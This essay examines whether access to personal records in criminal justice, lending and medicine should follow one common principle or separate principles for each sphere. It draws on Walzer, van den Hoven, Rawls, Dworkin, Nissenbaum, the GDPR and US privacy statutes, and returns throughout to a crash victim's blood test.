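# Fair access to data in criminal justice, commerce and health: one principle or several

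## Walzer's argument against a single principle, applied to information

Fair access to data concerns who may see a record, on what grounds, and who decides. The question arises wherever institutions keep files on people, as when courts list convictions, lenders pool repayment histories, and hospitals store test results. The person a record describes is the data subject, and the person or body that gets to see it is a recipient. A legislature can write one general rule for all such files or a different rule for each kind, and many legal systems mix the two.

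In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that no single principle could settle who should get every kind of good. He held that medical care, money and public office belong to different areas of social life, or spheres, and that people in each sphere have their own reasons for giving things to one another. If Walzer was right, and if access to information is a good like the others, criminal, commercial and medical records probably need separate principles. If he was wrong, or if information is a different kind of good, one common default with some additions for each sector may be enough.

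Suppose a driver reaches hospital after a crash, and the laboratory finds alcohol in her blood and early signs of liver disease. The doctor wants the result in order to choose a safe anaesthetic. The bank considering her mortgage application wants it because a serious illness can shorten a working life, and the police officer who attended the crash wants it too. Each has different grounds for seeing it. The doctor can point to the driver's need for treatment. The bank can point only to a bargain, in which she may disclose her health in exchange for a loan or take her business elsewhere. The officer relies on suspicion of an offence and a legal power to investigate it, whether or not she is ill or agrees. These reasons do not transfer well from one setting to another. A bank that paid a laboratory technician for the result would be committing bribery, and a doctor should not withhold treatment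 until the driver proves her innocence.

### Goods, their meanings and the principles that follow

The best-known theory of the kind Walzer attacked is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls began with primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which anybody needs to pursue any plan of life. He then asked what rule for sharing them people would agree on if none of them knew their own position or talents. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983, summarized Rawls's answer as the rule that an inequality in primary goods is unjustified unless it improves the overall position of the worst-off class. This rule applies to every primary good alike. Utilitarians are just as general when they call for the greatest total happiness, as are libertarians when they approve of any sale between a willing owner and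 a willing buyer.

Walzer objected that there is no universal list of goods for a single principle to distribute. His example was bread, as Reiner recounts in the essay collection *Walzer and Justice* (2025). Bread is food, but it is also the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath and what a host offers a guest. If a people believed that their gods wanted bread burned, it would not be obvious that eating it came first. A Rawlsian might answer that hungry people everywhere want bread for the same reason. Walzer partly conceded this for cases of extreme need. But a list limited to what starving people want does not help us decide who should get surgery, a judgeship or a mortgage.

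His positive argument starts from the claim that people make goods together. Nobody invents the idea of a public office or a medical treatment alone, and in making such things a society comes to share some idea of what each is for, which Walzer called the good's social meaning. He held that this meaning already supplies the distributive principle, the reason that settles who should get the good. Anyone who understands what medical care is also understands that it should go to the sick. Voters choose who holds political office, so a candidate has to persuade them. Money and commodities change hands by free exchange. Walzer thought people apply these principles all the time without a theory and notice at once when somebody mixes them up. For example, affection is a good reason to marry someone but a bad reason to appoint them to a public post.

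Walzer was therefore not much troubled by inequality inside a sphere. Some people will be richer than others, and some will win elections. If a government equalised everyone's money, which Walzer called simple equality, people would make different choices with it and their holdings would soon become unequal again. He objected instead to dominance. A good is dominant when it brings its owners many other goods to which they have no relevant claim, as when money gets someone votes, a university degree and a place ahead of sicker patients. The remedy is the blocked exchange, a rule against turning one good into another, such as the ban on buying votes. Where enough of these rules hold, the result is what Walzer called complex equality. One citizen may beat another to an office, but the office does not bring the winner better doctors or better schools for the children.

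Walzer called the opposite condition tyranny, a term he took from Pascal. *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil* (2022) quotes a translation in which Pascal's tyrant desires "power over the whole world and outside its own sphere". The paper adds that the tyranny is worse when holding one good becomes a condition of getting another. One of Walzer's historical cases is George Pullman, the railway-carriage manufacturer, who built a town around his factory and tried to govern his workers' lives as he governed his machines. Walzer's objection was to the power that came with owning the factory, which made Pullman something like an unelected mayor, and not to the ownership itself.

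Separating the spheres produces equality only if different people do well in different spheres. If the same people did best in all of them, guarding the boundaries would protect a ruling class. Walzer admitted that goods in a capitalist society convert into one another in subtle and indirect ways, but he thought human talents so various, and the goods people want so many, that a democrat should bet against one group winning everything. Shared records affect that bet, because when a hospital, an employer and a bank all read the same file, one bad fact can count against a person in all three places.

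### Van den Hoven's transfer to information

Walzer's book does not discuss privacy or information technology. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven applied its argument to information in the late 1990s, under the name informational injustice, and restated the idea in *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data* (2009). Van den Hoven argues that the meaning and value of information are local, so the rules about who gets access to it should fit the sphere it comes from. On this view, much of what people call a violation of privacy is really an improper transfer of data from one sphere to another.

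His main example is medical. Many patients don't object when doctors use their data to treat them, help their relatives or even cure strangers on the other side of the world, as long as they are certain that the use stays medical. They do object when an employer uses the data against them, or when someone uses it to refuse them a mortgage, a social benefit or a political post. Similarly, borrowers accept that a library uses their searches to improve its service, but resent anyone who uses those searches to judge their taste or character.

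Van den Hoven expects people to mind some uses of their data even when they gain from them and nobody loses. A librarian who knows a borrower's cholesterol level might recommend a book of low-fat recipes, and a doctor who knows that a patient borrowed a book about AIDS might ask some sensible questions. He sees Walzer's blocked exchanges in existing practice, for instance when a commercial bank takes over tasks from a social security agency and has to install software barriers between its public work and its lending. He also sees the same idea in purpose limitation. This rule, found in many data protection laws, forbids using data for something incompatible with the reason for collecting it. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its context, is closely related.

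Van den Hoven gave four moral reasons for protecting personal data, only one of which concerns spheres. The first is harm. When the Nazis occupied the Netherlands, they used its well-organised population register to find and deport Dutch Jews. Van den Hoven thinks it would be strange to call this a breach of privacy, since the occupiers used badly protected data to commit the worst of crimes. The second is inequality. A shopper who buys a coffee also hands over information about the purchase, usually without knowing what it is worth or what the small print permits, so the market in personal data needs rules to make it fair. The third is informational injustice, which occurs when data crosses the boundaries between spheres. The fourth is moral autonomy. People want to work out for themselves who they are and how to present themselves, and a detailed file held by someone else can fix an identity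 they are still trying to change.

Only informational injustice depends on there being separate spheres. Without them, the Dutch register would be just as deadly, the coffee drinker just as ill-informed, and the person with the thick file no freer to change. A legislator could therefore base one rule for every kind of record on harm, inequality and autonomy, without relying on Walzer. To show that separate principles are necessary, a defender of spheres has to find objections that those three reasons don't cover.

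Autonomy explains the case of the librarian with the low-fat cookbook fairly well, although it looks like such an objection because it involves no harm and no bad bargain. The borrower chose to appear at the library desk as a reader and finds that the librarian has been treating him as a heart patient. Van den Hoven remarks that several of the reasons usually apply at once, so it is hard to find a case that isolates one.

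The mortgage is a better test. An applicant refused a loan on medical grounds suffers the same harm as one refused for having no income, yet few people think a bank wrongs an applicant by asking about income. The medical refusal seems different because the bank has used the wrong kind of fact, which is the sort of judgment Walzer's theory is meant to explain. There is also a political reason to keep the idea of informational injustice. Van den Hoven thinks that liberals and communitarians (who give more weight to the claims of the community against the individual) can agree on the arguments from harm, inequality and injustice, whereas the autonomy argument relies on a liberal picture of the self that communitarians reject. A legislator who rejected informational injustice would lose one of the three arguments both camps accept.

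### How access to information differs from bread and votes

Even so, the mortgage example does not follow directly from Walzer's rule, which forbids giving someone a good merely because they hold an unrelated one, without regard to what the first good means. A loan is money that the borrower is supposed to repay, and a serious liver disease bears on whether the driver will manage to. A bank that considered the blood test would be taking the meaning of a loan into account. If its conduct is still unjust, the injustice must lie in the bank's knowing about the disease, which Walzer's rule, applied to loans, does not cover. Van den Hoven needs a rule about the knowledge itself, and there the comparison with other goods is weaker.

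The most obvious difference is that two people can have the same information at once, but they cannot both eat the same bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Technology and Moral Values* points out that digital information can be copied without destroying the original, so no physical obstacle limits its spread, and the only reasons left to limit it are moral or economic. The doctor's reading of the blood test takes nothing away from the bank or the police. Questions about how big a share each should have, which fill most books on distributive justice, hardly arise, and distributing this kind of information means deciding who may know what about whom.

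The words "about whom" refer to someone missing from Walzer's standard cases, the data subject. In vote-buying, a rich citizen gains and poorer citizens lose, and all of them want the same good, political influence. The driver does not compete with the bank for her blood test result, which she already knows or can ask for. She loses because the bank has learned it too. Dominance can then take two forms that are easy to confuse. A recipient may use money or power to get the file, which is close to what Walzer described. Or a fact in the file may count against the data subject where it should not, as when her illness damages her standing as a borrower. A ban on selling medical files would stop the bank from buying the result, but it would not help the driver if the bank simply asked about her liver on a form.

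Holding data in bulk can also be a source of dominance, even when no particular data subject is harmed. *Blind-sided by privacy*, an article on the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built for smartphones during the Covid-19 pandemic, notes that Walzer never described a sphere of digital goods. It nevertheless uses his theory to criticise what it calls sphere transgression, the conversion of an advantage in technology into influence over health and medicine. A company could gain such influence without leaking any patient's file, and a rule written to protect data subjects would then miss it. *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* warns against treating the spread of technology companies into health as simply an invasion of medicine by the market. The companies and their public partners both justify their projects by appeal to values from several spheres outside the market, which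 the article takes as a sign that several spheres are present at once. On a smaller scale, the driver's blood test also belonged to more than one sphere, since it was both a medical record and a piece of evidence from the moment the nurse drew the blood.

Unlike bread, information also changes in meaning depending on what the reader already knows. Van den Hoven retells a story in which a priest at a party says that his first penitent confessed to a murder. Later another man arrives and tells the company that he was the priest's first penitent. Neither remark reveals much alone, but together they identify a murderer. *Science Facing Interoperability* extends this worry to linked computer systems. When software can search for patterns across all of them, the spheres become permeable because the search does not take account of where a fact came from. A list of library loans, for example, can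 then reveal a person's medical condition without anyone opening a medical file.

A single principle, equal access for all, is hard to argue with when information is not about identifiable people, because one person's use leaves no less for others and there is no data subject to harm. Van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues (2012) argued in *FuturICT*, the ethical case for a large European project to model society with data, that a broad range of knowledge about society should be open to every citizen on equal terms, partly to counter the growth of private information monopolies. The case for different principles in different spheres therefore concerns personal records.

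The philosopher Michael Nagenborg wanted to use Walzer's idea of spheres in the design of computer systems, but thought that citing Walzer was not enough to justify doing so. *Designing Spheres of Informational Justice* (Nagenborg, 2009) examines the challenges of applying the idea to privacy. One is deciding how many spheres there are and how to close them off from one another. Another is saying what privacy is in Walzer's scheme. Nagenborg sees at least three possibilities: privacy might be a social good in its own right, it might be closely tied to one or several other goods, or it might be a human right.

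He left the choice open, but it matters to anyone deciding between common and separate rules. If privacy is tied to other goods, then medical privacy takes its rule from medicine and financial privacy from commerce, so the principles are separate. If it is a social good of its own, it might well have a single principle for hospitals and banks alike. If it is a human right, a minimum standard applies in every sphere. Walzer could accept such a minimum, since in a preface to the German edition he answered the charge of relativism by pointing to his support for a minimum theory of human rights. Van den Hoven's medical and library examples fit the view that privacy is tied to other goods, yet his arguments from harm and autonomy fit the human right view at least as well. Johnson's *Distributive Justice in Information Privacy* objects to confining privacy to questions of access. Drawing on work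 on environmental justice, it argues that groups also need recognition and a part in the decisions.

### Disagreement about what a good means

Nagenborg also conceded that it has become hard to speak of a common understanding of privacy within a society. This is a serious problem for a theory that derives its principles from common understandings, and Dworkin's 1983 attack on Walzer centred on the lack of them. Walzer took Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for the old and the poor, as evidence that Americans treat medicine as something to provide according to need. Dworkin replied that Americans also let the rich buy much better care than the poor ever get, and asked why that should not count as part of medicine's social meaning. Even people who want some free care for everyone disagree about whether it should include elective surgery or heart transplants. Dworkin concluded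 that if the members of a society are arguing about a principle, they do not share it, and Walzer has no shared meaning to interpret.

Walzer wrote that where understandings conflict, a just society should be faithful to the disagreement and have institutions to express and adjudicate it. Dworkin's review called this mysterious. He suspected that Walzer was relying on an unstated premise: that a fixed set of spheres exists in advance, and that a community which puts a good into one of them has to accept everything that goes with that sphere. Without that premise, paying for some medical care out of taxes would not commit Americans to equal care for all. Dworkin's deeper objection was that people use the idea of justice to criticise their conventions, and a theory that derives justice from those conventions gives them no basis for doing so.

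Walzer answered Dworkin in The New York Review of Books that July. He denied that spheres are fixed. People have to discover them by looking at a particular society, their boundaries shift, and some goods may have mixed principles. People from radically different cultures may have no common ground, he wrote, and then they have to reach a settlement through politics. But he thought most American quarrels take place inside one tradition, between people who interpret the same meanings differently. Both sides in the dispute over affirmative action, for example, appeal to the idea that offices should go to people with talent. Walzer's model for settling such quarrels was Dworkin's imaginary judge Hercules, who decides hard cases by working out the political morality that a community's laws presuppose. Walzer added that social critics usually work in the same way, by complaining, for instance,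 that punishment falls on the poor instead of on the guilty.

In his rejoinder to Walzer, Dworkin offered three interpretations of American medicine: a market with some inconsistent exceptions, a system based on need with some backsliding, or the existing mixture, understood as principled. When two interpretations fit the record about equally well, Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, picks the one closer to abstract justice. Dworkin argued that Walzer could use this method only by accepting a standard of justice that does not depend on convention, and that without it he had no way to rank the interpretations.

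The same three readings apply to medical records. One person may see confidentiality as the rule and its exceptions for courts or public health as unprincipled. Another may see the records as a useful social resource that doctors control too tightly, and a third may think the present mixture is right. Dworkin's argument seems stronger in contested cases like the driver's blood test. Everyone agrees that the hospital took the sample to treat her, but this does not settle whether the officer may read the result.

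Still, the shared understanding of the medical record settles who has to justify access to it. Both sides accept that the record is there for treatment, so the officer has to give a reason and the doctor does not. That is much less than Walzer claimed, but more than Dworkin's phrase about the tradition running out "where the dispute begins" would suggest. Other early readers were also divided. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, sided with Dworkin, finding that shared meanings neglect social diversity and provide no clear method for resolving conflict. Bernard Williams, reviewing Dworkin's *A Matter of Principle* in the *London Review of Books*, thought that Dworkin had rather loftily denounced a theory with more to offer on equality than he allowed.

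Forty years later, the sociologist Steven Lukes was still asking the question in the title of his chapter in the 2025 volume, "Whatever Happened to Shared Understandings? Do They Survive?" Walzer closed the book with a response to his commentators. Reiner, who edited it, defends Walzer by arguing that the agreement is about underlying values, not policy. Walzer did not think Americans agreed on a national health service, and he wrote while Ronald Reagan was winning elections on a promise to cut welfare. He thought they shared a commitment to health and long life, which people in other ages valued less, and he concluded from that commitment that medicine should be socialised. In Reiner's view, an opponent has to show either that Americans do not care so much about longevity, or that caring about it is compatible with selling medical care as a commodity.

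People can agree on the value of a good and still disagree about how to distribute it. Many people want to live long and also think that a market with a safety net is the best way to achieve this. Dworkin accused Walzer of ruling out roughly this possibility in advance. The deeper a shared commitment is, the more policies are compatible with it. Nearly everyone values health and wants to be able to speak freely to a doctor, so a hospital should not send test results to employers. These shared values are much less help in deciding whether a researcher should get ten thousand test results to study liver disease. Reiner himself calls recent migration, and the cultural diversity it brings, a stark test for the theory.

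In *Defending the Medical Sphere* (2025), from the same volume, Margo Trappenburg defends part of Walzer's view on different grounds. Trappenburg argues that the theory proved its worth during the marketisation of the 1980s to the early 2000s, when the principle of medical care according to need held up. Professional norms did worse, and the rule that doctors should not advertise disappeared. Medical confidentiality looks more like the rule against advertising than the principle of need, since it governs how doctors behave and not who gets treated. A health service could therefore keep treating people strictly according to need while steadily leaking their records.

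Trappenburg is also wary of a newer fashion in government, in which civil servants are supposed to give each citizen a tailor-made package of help and ignore the boundaries between spheres. She argues that looking at people from one angle at a time prevents the agencies that hand out benefits from abusing their power. An official who can see a claimant's debts, diagnosis and arrest record on one screen could withhold a benefit because of an unrelated diagnosis or arrest. The argument works even if Dworkin was right about shared meanings, because it relies only on what officials can do with a complete view of someone's life. But a legislature that accepted it would not need a separate principle for each sphere, because it could tell every agency to look only at what its own task requires.

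## The case for a common default and how sector rules relate to it

A common default is an access rule that applies in every sphere unless there is a reason for a different rule in a particular sphere. An order that every agency look only at the data its own task requires is one example. A common default is practical because people can learn one set of rights and use it against a hospital or a shop, and because new kinds of records, such as fitness watch readings, are covered as soon as they exist. But the claim that a single principle of justice justifies the rule everywhere needs a different argument from the claim that the same procedure suits institutions that work on different principles.

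### Information as a primary good

Rawls's theory is the obvious source of a single principle. If information counts as one of his primary goods, his rules for sharing income and opportunity apply to it too. Rawls never said this. Duff (2006) notes in *Neo-Rawlsian Co-ordinates* that Rawls never mentions the information age, and that even his last writings describe principles for running an industrial economy. Others extended his theory to information, including van den Hoven, whose idea of informational injustice comes from Walzer. In *Equal access and social justice*, van den Hoven argued that access to data relevant to a person's legitimate purposes in life is a primary good, because the designers of information systems shape what people can do just as much as the designers of schools and tax systems.

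Both of Rawls's principles would then apply. The liberty principle gives everyone an equal claim to an adequate set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second principle requires fair equality of opportunity for positions and includes the rule about the worst-off class, called the difference principle. Suppose a university subscribes to a legal database that nobody else in town can afford. The arrangement is just under the difference principle if it does more for the town's poorest residents than any alternative would, perhaps because law students use the database to give them free advice.

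Most of this literature is about people who have too little information. In *Distributive Justice and the Value of Information* (2009), Van den Hoven and Emma Rooksby cite a United Nations study which found that people in high-income countries were more than twenty-two times as likely to use the internet in the early 2000s as people in low-income ones. Rawlsians and their critics disagree about what the difference principle implies for such gaps. Duff reports that Fallis recommends the principle as the goal of digital divide policy, while Hendrix blames Rawls's tolerance of economic inequality for results like the underfunding of school technology in poor parts of the American South.

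Duff argues for a single theory on grounds of method. He thinks information ethics is stuck because writers take up freedom of information, media concentration or intellectual property one at a time and make moral claims about each without relating them to an overall position. The same complaint applies to defenders of separate spheres. If medical records have one principle and credit files another, someone still has to decide what should happen when a bank asks for a medical record, because neither principle covers that case on its own.

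The difference principle doesn't cover it either, because that principle concerns shares. The driver from the crash does not need more access to her blood test, and it would be odd to let a bank read it because the bank's poorest customers would benefit. Duff doesn't propose this. He discusses privacy and surveillance under the liberty principle, and uses the difference principle only for unequal access to information and technology. A Rawlsian could therefore hold that the same liberty protects people's records in hospitals and in banks. That would be a common principle for personal data, but it has little content so far, since Duff says mainly that privacy needs more hard thinking in an age of surveillance.

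Rawlsians also have to decide which information counts as a primary good. Duff (2011), in *The Rawls-Tawney theorem and the digital divide in postindustrial society*, counts only certain categories of information, and van den Hoven counts only data relevant to someone's legitimate purposes. But a bank's wish to avoid bad loans is legitimate, and liver disease is relevant to it. To keep the blood test from the bank, a Rawlsian has to say which facts may serve which purposes, a question Walzer's spheres were an attempt to answer.

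### Common procedures and the purposes they leave open

A legislature can put off choosing a principle by making everyone who keeps records follow the same steps. The fair information practice principles, which go back to a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, took this approach. Digital Policy Portal's *New Approaches to Information Privacy* (2016) lists the report's five principles as transparency, use limitation, access and correction, data quality, and security. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built on them to produce eight principles that most later data protection laws draw on.

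Under two of the OECD principles, an organisation must specify why it wants personal data by the time it collects them, and may then use them only for those purposes or for others "not incompatible" with them. Any other use requires the data subject's consent or the authority of law. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, contains a version of this rule called purpose limitation. To judge whether a new use is compatible, an organisation must consider the factors listed in Article 6, which include the link between the old purpose and the new one, the setting in which it collected the data, and the possible consequences for the person.

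This approach needs much less agreement than Walzer's theory, because nobody has to work out what medicine means to Americans or to the Dutch. An inspector compares what the hospital does with what it announced, and can do the same for a shop, a school or a future industry. Dworkin's objection that people who are arguing about a meaning do not share it hardly applies.

Helen Nissenbaum objects that the rule does not say which purposes are acceptable. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) described purpose specification as having only "indexical" meaning, like the words "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who says them and when. Suppose the hospital's admission form states that it collects blood results for treatment and for credit assessment by partner banks. A bank that reads the driver's result is then acting within the specified purposes.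 Other principles have the same gap, because the purpose also determines what data an organisation may collect and how secure and accurate the data need to be. Nissenbaum credits the law professor Fred Cate with making the point earlier, in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, a book chapter that he submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2009. Cate thought the rule had a glaring loophole unless something limited which purposes were legitimate.

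In comments that Nissenbaum quotes, the telephone company AT&T wanted firms to be free to describe their uses of data in very broad categories, such as "for marketing purposes". It argued that the newer online media are powerful because they allow uses that nobody expected when the data was collected.

This objection applies less to the GDPR than to the OECD text, because the GDPR requires purposes to be legitimate as well as specified and requires organisations to have one of six legal grounds, such as a contract or a legal obligation. Article 9 also prohibits any use of health data outside a list of exceptions, so the hospital's admission form would probably fail in Europe. But it would fail because European legislators made a judgment about health data in particular, which a procedure that treated all data alike could not have provided.

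Consent runs into a similar difficulty when it serves as a rule for everything. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, describes a "transparency paradox". A privacy notice that covers every flow of data is too long and complicated for people to read, and a short one leaves out details that would affect their decision. Patients who agree to surgery don't understand much of it either, but they can rely on the surgeon's training, certification boards and professional codes. Internet users have only the consent form, so consent is a weaker safeguard on a website than in a hospital. Nissenbaum nevertheless accepts that notice and consent might be the best approach available until better supports develop, and that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. Both concessions are reasons for having some default, even a weak one.

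### Contextual integrity and the mortgage application

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity started from Walzer's spheres. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) used them to argue that surveillance in public places can violate a right to privacy and amount to injustice or even tyranny, although the people watched are in plain view. The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, which need not mean secrecy or control by the data subject.

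Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five parameters of each norm that governs a flow of information: sender, recipient, data subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition on which information passes from one party to another, for instance in confidence, for a price, or because a law requires it. In Nissenbaum's example, a mortgage applicant signs a waiver that allows the bank (the recipient) to obtain her credit report from Equifax, a credit bureau (the sender). The applicant is the data subject, the information type is the contents of the report, and the transmission principle is the signed waiver.

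A flow may follow an established norm that is bad, so Nissenbaum adds a three-layer evaluation. She uses the mortgage only to introduce the parameters, but the layers are easy to apply to it. The first layer is the interests of the people affected. The bank learns whether the applicant has repaid earlier loans, a reliable borrower probably gets a better offer, and someone with an old missed payment loses. The second is general moral and political values, which raise the questions of whether the applicant can correct a mistake in the file and how freely she consents if every lender requires her signature. The third is the purposes of the context. Lending is supposed to get money to people who will pay it back, and the credit report helps with that. On the whole the flow seems to pass, though an applicant with no borrowing history might object.

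Each of the following cases changes one parameter and keeps the other four fixed. If the recipient is an employer, the applicant's waiver may be just as genuine, but a record of late payments has a doubtful connection with doing a job well, and the flow now has to serve hiring. If the applicant sends the report herself, the bank receives the same kind of report with her agreement, but she could leave out a default, and the original arrangement relied on a sender who had no reason to flatter her. If the data subject is her brother, who will live in the house but won't sign for the loan, her waiver gives the bank no right to read his report, and a rule that required only a signature would miss this. If the transmission principle changes, so that the bureau sells her report to the bank before she has applied for anything, the bank learns the same facts, but about somebody who never asked it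 for money.

Information type is the parameter that matters most to the dispute over spheres. Suppose the driver's credit report includes her blood test, and she has signed the usual waiver. The report is now more useful to the bank, but sharing the test can work against the purposes of medicine. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors repeatedly or not seek help, and so endanger their own health and other people's. The waiver does not solve this, since much of the harm falls on people who did not sign it.

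Nissenbaum's approach fixes the weak point in applying Walzer's rule to the mortgage. She can accept that the disease is relevant to repayment, because she asks how the flow of information affects the context it came from.

It is less clear that this makes medical records subject to a principle of their own. The argument is that sick people will avoid doctors, and a legislator with a single rule against causing harm could count that as part of the harm. The third layer helps the legislator notice this harm, since someone who weighed only the driver's interests against the bank's would leave the other patients out.

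All five parameters would stay the same if the bank, having obtained the credit report under the waiver and granted the mortgage, later used the report to select customers for an expensive credit card. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged her to add a parameter for use, and pointed out how often American health and financial privacy rules refer to it. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Purpose limitation does not specify which purposes are good, but it deals with this case directly, provided that the bank named only the mortgage when it asked for the report.

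The theory also begins with a presumption in favour of established norms. Nissenbaum defends these norms as settled accommodations of many interests, but concedes that critics may find this naive, because practices often become established by suiting the powerful. She also concedes that people dispute the purposes of a context, for example whether medicine should put prevention before cure, or whether care should depend on ability to pay. Dworkin's objection to Walzer therefore applies to the third layer almost unchanged. She hopes that a careful evaluation will expose a bad convention at least as well as any other method. The evaluation doesn't always favour the data subject. She thinks the purposes of health care can justify passing a patient's details to public health officials against the patient's wishes, to stop a disease from spreading.

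Contextual integrity applies the same parameters and layers to every flow, but the answers vary with the context. A legislature could adopt it as a uniform method of making rules and still end up with quite different rules for banks and hospitals.

### Why a social sphere is not an industry

If a legislature wants rules to vary by context, the easiest boundaries to draw are around industries. Nissenbaum argued against this in 2015 while commenting on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama White House unveiled in February 2012. It included a right to expect companies to handle personal data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data". Companies and trade associations endorsed the idea in general, but in their comments they tended to use "context" to mean a technology, a business model or an industry.

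If a business model defines the context, then any practice a company finds profitable fits that context. An industry standard is somewhat better, because competing firms have reason to adopt practices that customers like. But the biggest firms may still get the standard they want, and Nissenbaum objected that the information industry would be writing the rules meant to restrain it. Defining contexts by industry also leaves out families, religion and politics, or includes only their commercial side. Her alternative is to define contexts by social sphere, and the companies that sell services in a sphere don't set its purposes. For example, hospitals, insurers and drug companies could agree on a way of sharing records that suited them all and still make patients afraid to see a doctor.

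Nissenbaum's example is the telephone. An American statute lets a telephone company's staff intercept or use the content of calls only in limited circumstances, such as when necessary to provide the service or protect the company's property. A rule that took the company's business model as the context might have let it scan conversations for customers' commercial interests. Nissenbaum thinks the statute was a brilliant compromise, because people use telephones for intimate, political and business conversations and would be more guarded if they thought the company was listening. She adds that a doctor has the same duty of confidentiality on the phone as in the surgery. She would give all developers of mobile apps the same basic duties, plus others that depend on what each app is for. One could expect Fitbit, which makes activity trackers, to treat its data differently from the taxi service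 Uber.

### Several principles and a shared minimum

Norms can differ between spheres even when the principles behind them are the same. Pluralists about justice think the principles differ too, but disagree about how strictly to keep them apart. In *In Defence of Pure Pluralism* (2000), Trappenburg found two theories in Walzer's *Spheres of Justice*. Pure pluralism emphasises the separation of the spheres and, as far as possible, takes every criterion of distribution from within a sphere. Mitigated pluralism plays down the separation and relies on criteria that hold across or between spheres. The mitigated version had become popular with Walzer's friendlier critics, apparently because they did not want to attribute so rigid a theory as the pure one to him. Trappenburg, also a friendly critic, defended the pure version.

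The choice between pure and mitigated pluralism greatly affects who may see a record. A strict pure pluralist would open a medical file only for medical reasons, so the officer from the crash could see the driver's result only if that served health. A mitigated pluralist could apply one test to any request that crosses a boundary, such as whether the intrusion is proportionate to the need. Pure pluralism is simpler to apply and harder to erode, and it fits Trappenburg's later praise of officials who look at citizens from one angle at a time. But it is difficult to accept in full, since it seems to keep a murderer's hospital file from every court. Even a pure pluralist who follows Walzer uses one rule that belongs to no particular sphere, Walzer's ban on converting one good into another.

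The British political theorist David Miller derives principles of justice from the relationship among the people involved, whereas Walzer derives them from what a good means to the people who share it. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), Miller matched need with close communities, desert with associations that people join for their own advantage, and equality with citizenship. *Justice in context* (Buckley, 2012) quotes Miller's view that principles will not generally clash once the context is properly specified. Buckley gives organ transplants as an example that supports this view. First come, first served makes little sense for kidneys because the operation's long-term success depends on a biological match.

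Buckley objects that arguments about principles too easily become arguments about how to describe the context. In the case of the driver's blood test, the doctor describes a patient under treatment and the officer describes a suspect under investigation. Both descriptions are accurate, but each implies a different principle. More evidence might not help, because people can agree on all the facts and still weigh them differently. Buckley tried to repair the theory but could not find a contextual way of deciding between principles when two contexts conflict. This gap is particularly serious for records, because disputes about them so often start when a record leaves one context for another.

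Walzer gave his own account of what different societies share in *Thick and Thin* (1994). A thick morality belongs to a particular people, with their history and institutions, and a thin one is the part of it that outsiders can recognise. He opened with a 1989 march in Prague, where demonstrators carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Watching on television, Walzer understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, but he did not know how they would organise health care. The thin morality forbids such things as murder, torture and tyranny, while distributive justice is mostly thick. Reiner cites Walzer's example that the idea of offices open to everyone on equal terms depends on the notion of a career, which is a modern invention.

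A minimum of this sort would condemn the Nazi use of the Dutch population register in any society, but it would not settle whether a lender may consider a ten-year-old loan default. The OECD principles go well beyond this minimum, for example by including a right to see and correct one's own file, so thin morality alone cannot justify the common default. Its defenders must appeal either to a fairly thick idea of fairness that some societies share, or to the reasons van den Hoven gave that do not depend on spheres, such as harm and unequal bargaining power.

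### How a sector rule can relate to a default

A default permits some transfers of data, forbids others, and leaves some open because its terms are general. A sector rule fills in the default when it settles one of these open cases. For example, a general law may forbid banks to keep data longer than necessary, and a banking rule may set the limit at six years for loan files. A sector rule tightens the default when it forbids something the default permits, and overrides it when it permits something the default forbids.

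A sector rule that fills in the default does not need a separate principle. The banking rule, for example, only applies the general one. A rule that tightens the default might not need one either. A legislature could protect diagnoses more strictly than shoe sizes because a leaked diagnosis does more damage. A rule that overrides the default is the most likely to rest on a principle specific to its sector, but even that needs checking, because a general principle can have general exceptions.

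European Union law contains all three relations. The GDPR is the default for companies and most public bodies. Article 88 allows member states to fill it in with more specific rules on employees' data, and Article 9 allows them to tighten it with further conditions on genetic, biometric and health data. Articles 6 and 23 allow a legislature to override it by authorising a use that would otherwise be incompatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, if this is necessary and proportionate to protect certain interests, such as the prevention of crime.

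The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR when public authorities prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. Each member state had to turn it into national law. Its principles, listed in Article 4, closely resemble the GDPR's, with small differences. Both require data to be processed lawfully and fairly, but the directive leaves out the GDPR's transparency requirement because a detective cannot tell a suspect about every inquiry. The GDPR limits data to what is necessary, while the directive requires that they not be excessive. Police may reuse data for a different criminal investigation if a law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. They need specific legal authority to use the data for anything outside law enforcement. If the hospital gave the driver's result to the officer, the GDPR would govern the hospital's decision to hand it over, and the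 national law based on the directive would govern what the officer did with it.

The United States has sector statutes but no general federal default. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers consumer reports, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers financial institutions, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. The Privacy Act of 1974 put much of the 1973 report into law, but only for federal agencies. Where no statute applies, a company may generally do as it likes with personal data, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against it for deceiving people or treating them unfairly. About twenty states have general consumer privacy laws, which usually exempt data or companies that the federal statutes already cover.

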